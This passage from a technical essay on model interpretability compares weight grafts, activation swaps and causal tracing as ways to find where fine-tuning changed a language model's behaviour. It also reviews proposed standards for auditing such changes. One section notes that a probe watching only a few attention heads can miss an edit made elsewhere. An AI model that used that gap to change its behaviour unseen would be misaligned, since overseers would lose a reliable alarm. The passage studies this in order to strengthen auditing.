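How much a graft appears to transfer depends on the outcome measured. Grafting layers 8 to 15 into the Llama base raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25 to 59 per cent, and grafting the final normalisation and output matrix raised it to 47 per cent. Grafting both raised it to 81 per cent, so the two effects were additive. This is a large transfer judged by direction alone, but the same hybrid completed only 10 of 120 revision tasks. On a score that penalises edits of the wrong size, it did slightly worse than the ungrafted base and much worse than a control with scattered layers grafted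 instead.

In Gemma, grafting layers 21 to 30 with the output part raised directional accuracy from 51 to 74 per cent and completed tasks from 1 to 11 out of 120. A control graft of scattered layers with the output part reached 64 per cent and 3 tasks. Jiang and colleagues call the Gemma result partial transfer, whereas the Llama graft failed their criterion. The verdicts differ partly because the criteria did. For Llama, the size of the edits had to be at least as accurate as in the control, and the Gemma graft would have failed that test too. Jiang and colleagues also haven't finished confirming the Gemma result on new cases.

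The activation swaps failed in all three pairs, but this is weak evidence that activations don't carry the ability. In Llama, the researchers replaced states only over the words of the feedback message and left later positions unchanged. They acknowledge that a mechanism may exist outside the places they tested.

For all three pairs, the results support the claim that revision suffers when the chosen layers lose their instruction-tuned weights, but not that those layers contain the ability to revise. In Qwen, neither the swaps nor the grafts transferred any useful part of that ability.

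### Why a successful repair does not prove origin

In network A, the small network whose only relevant change is in layer 1, subtracting 1 from the output after layer 3 would repair the descendant perfectly on the test input. This repair shows that the answer can be changed at layer 3, but not which weights training changed.

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they tried to find where language models store facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds random noise to the name of the subject so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. The results suggested editing facts in the early to middle feed-forward layers, and their editing method, ROME, worked well there.

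*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the two results were connected. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with how successfully the fact could be replaced by editing that layer. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing finds the right place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

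These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in any comparison.

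They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that tracing is useless, because it shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where one can change the model's output.

A later study, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), strengthens the objection. Starting from an earlier method for making a model more truthful, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B to separate true from false answers, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same to random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most readers would take this as good evidence that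 truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits they could find. For each set of heads, they used pairs of true and false answers to train a small LoRA-style adapter that could act only through those heads. Random sets now often did as well as the selected one, and nearly as well as an adapter that could use every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective by themselves, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

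The first comparison had random controls but still failed, because the edit suited the selected heads better. The probes and the fixed vectors came from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe would tend to get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit can't by itself be evidence of localisation, whatever the behaviour. One counterexample is enough to reject the general inference, but it doesn't show that every behaviour can be edited equally well everywhere. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions.

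Neither study compared a base with its descendant, but the objection applies to many repairs of fine-tuned models. A trained edit can create a new mechanism wherever it has enough influence on the output. The repair that replaced 17 attention heads to correct bad medical advice was more constrained, because each replacement came from the original model. But the search kept whichever heads improved the score, so it also selected for places where an intervention works.

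Weight restoration is better evidence because it has no values to optimise and can only put back weights that the base already had. If undoing the changes in one block removes the deviation, leaves the model otherwise intact and works much better than undoing equal-sized blocks elsewhere, the deviation depended on those changes. Other layers may still be part of the origin, and a later fine-tune could produce the same behaviour through different weights.

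### Proposed standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues, whose model stopped recommending urgent care after training on bad medical advice, argue that developers need common standards for explaining such changes. They propose ten requirements in four groups:

| Group | What an explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both checkpoints under matched conditions; name the layers or other components that changed; separate differences related to the behaviour from those that are not |
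| Validity | Hold up under rephrased prompts and new training seeds; be specific to the training under study |
| Actionability | Make causal claims that an intervention can test; identify something that can correct the behaviour |
| Monitoring | Find when during training the explanation first appears; link every claim to its data and files; state which claims are only correlational |

They also wrote a sample "transition report", a document that a company could show to an auditor after updating a model. It covers their smallest model, which has 24 layers. The checkpoints differ most at layer 22, as measured by linear CKA. The pattern of differences across layers hardly changed with rephrased prompts or across three training seeds (a correlation of 0.99 in both cases). The sample report labels the finding "correlational" and describes layer 22 as a candidate. The label is right because repeating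 a measurement can show that it is stable but not that the layer is a cause.

In the sample report's activation swaps, the swap at layer 22 partly restored the urgent-care advice, removing about 65 per cent of the deviation. The reverse swap reproduced the full deviation, lowering the original model's rate of such advice from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. Replacing the fine-tuned model's state at layer 3 had no significant effect. The report concludes that layer 22 is "causally involved".

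This wording is acceptable if it means that the state at layer 22 carries the difference. But the comparison with layer 3 doesn't single out layer 22, because a state so near the output includes the effects of almost all the layers below it. Swaps at layers 18 to 21 would have been a stricter comparison.

In the larger models that Ciaperoni and colleagues tested, the swaps do little to confirm the choice of layer. Linear CKA was lowest at the last layer in all three, where a swap trivially reproduces the other model's output. The researchers therefore rescaled each coordinate before calculating CKA. This pointed to layer 13 in a 32-layer Llama model. In Qwen3 4B it pointed to layer 15, but swaps there produced some degenerate answers, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5 14B it pointed to the last layer again, and they used the third-to-last, as in the smallest model. The swaps moved the answers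 towards the original model's in all three models, including the two where the researchers used a different layer from the one CKA indicated.

The proposal's main weakness for finding causal origin is that it doesn't distinguish layers that carry a change from layers that produce it. An activation swap alone meets its requirement for causal evidence. The sample report includes no weight swaps, yet it offers regulators a "candidate causal chain" from fine-tuning to the shift at layer 22 to the lower rate of urgent-care advice. Readers could easily conclude that training changed the behaviour at layer 22. Weight swaps would be easy to run because the fine-tuning used LoRA, so switching off the adapters in one block of layers at a time restores the original weights there exactly.

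Requiring an explanation to be specific to the training is more useful. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent symptoms. The original model then recommended urgent care more often, while the model trained on bad medical advice hardly reacted. A control model fine-tuned on creative writing, which they call a placebo, didn't react significantly either, so the loss of sensitivity wasn't specific to the bad advice.

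### When the onset may be enough

Many users arguably don't need all this. Someone who monitors new versions of a model wants to know whether an old problem has returned, and an alarm can be reliable without identifying the responsible weights. Calculating an onset takes only ordinary runs of the two checkpoints, with no hybrids that might break down. Ciaperoni and colleagues themselves recommend similarity measures for triage, a first pass that narrows the search.

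The argument is convincing for monitoring a known deviation. In the invented audit, a probe at layer 18 or slightly later could be a better alarm than one at layers 6 to 9, because later training might bring the forbidden promises back through other weights, and a probe above those weights might detect the promises.

An alarm is less convincing when it covers only a small part of the network. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness through a few heads works only if those heads are the only place that controls it, or at least a necessary one. If an edit to other heads can change the answers, the monitored heads may show nothing unusual. Reading the complete state at a layer reduces this risk, since that state includes the output of every layer below. It still misses changes in later layers, so it makes sense to also keep testing the model's answers.

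The case for triage depends on how much work it would take to test every block. A 32-layer model has eight blocks of four layers, and restoring and grafting all eight takes 16 hybrids and no training. Anyone who can record the activations of both checkpoints usually has their weights too, and could run all of these tests. In the invented audit, starting at the onset would have wasted the first test.

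A shortlist is more useful when there are thousands of components to test, such as single neurons. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence, from their reasoning grafts, that activations can produce a good shortlist. But they chose the layers with the largest displacement, so their result doesn't show that the first layer with a visible difference would be an equally good starting point.
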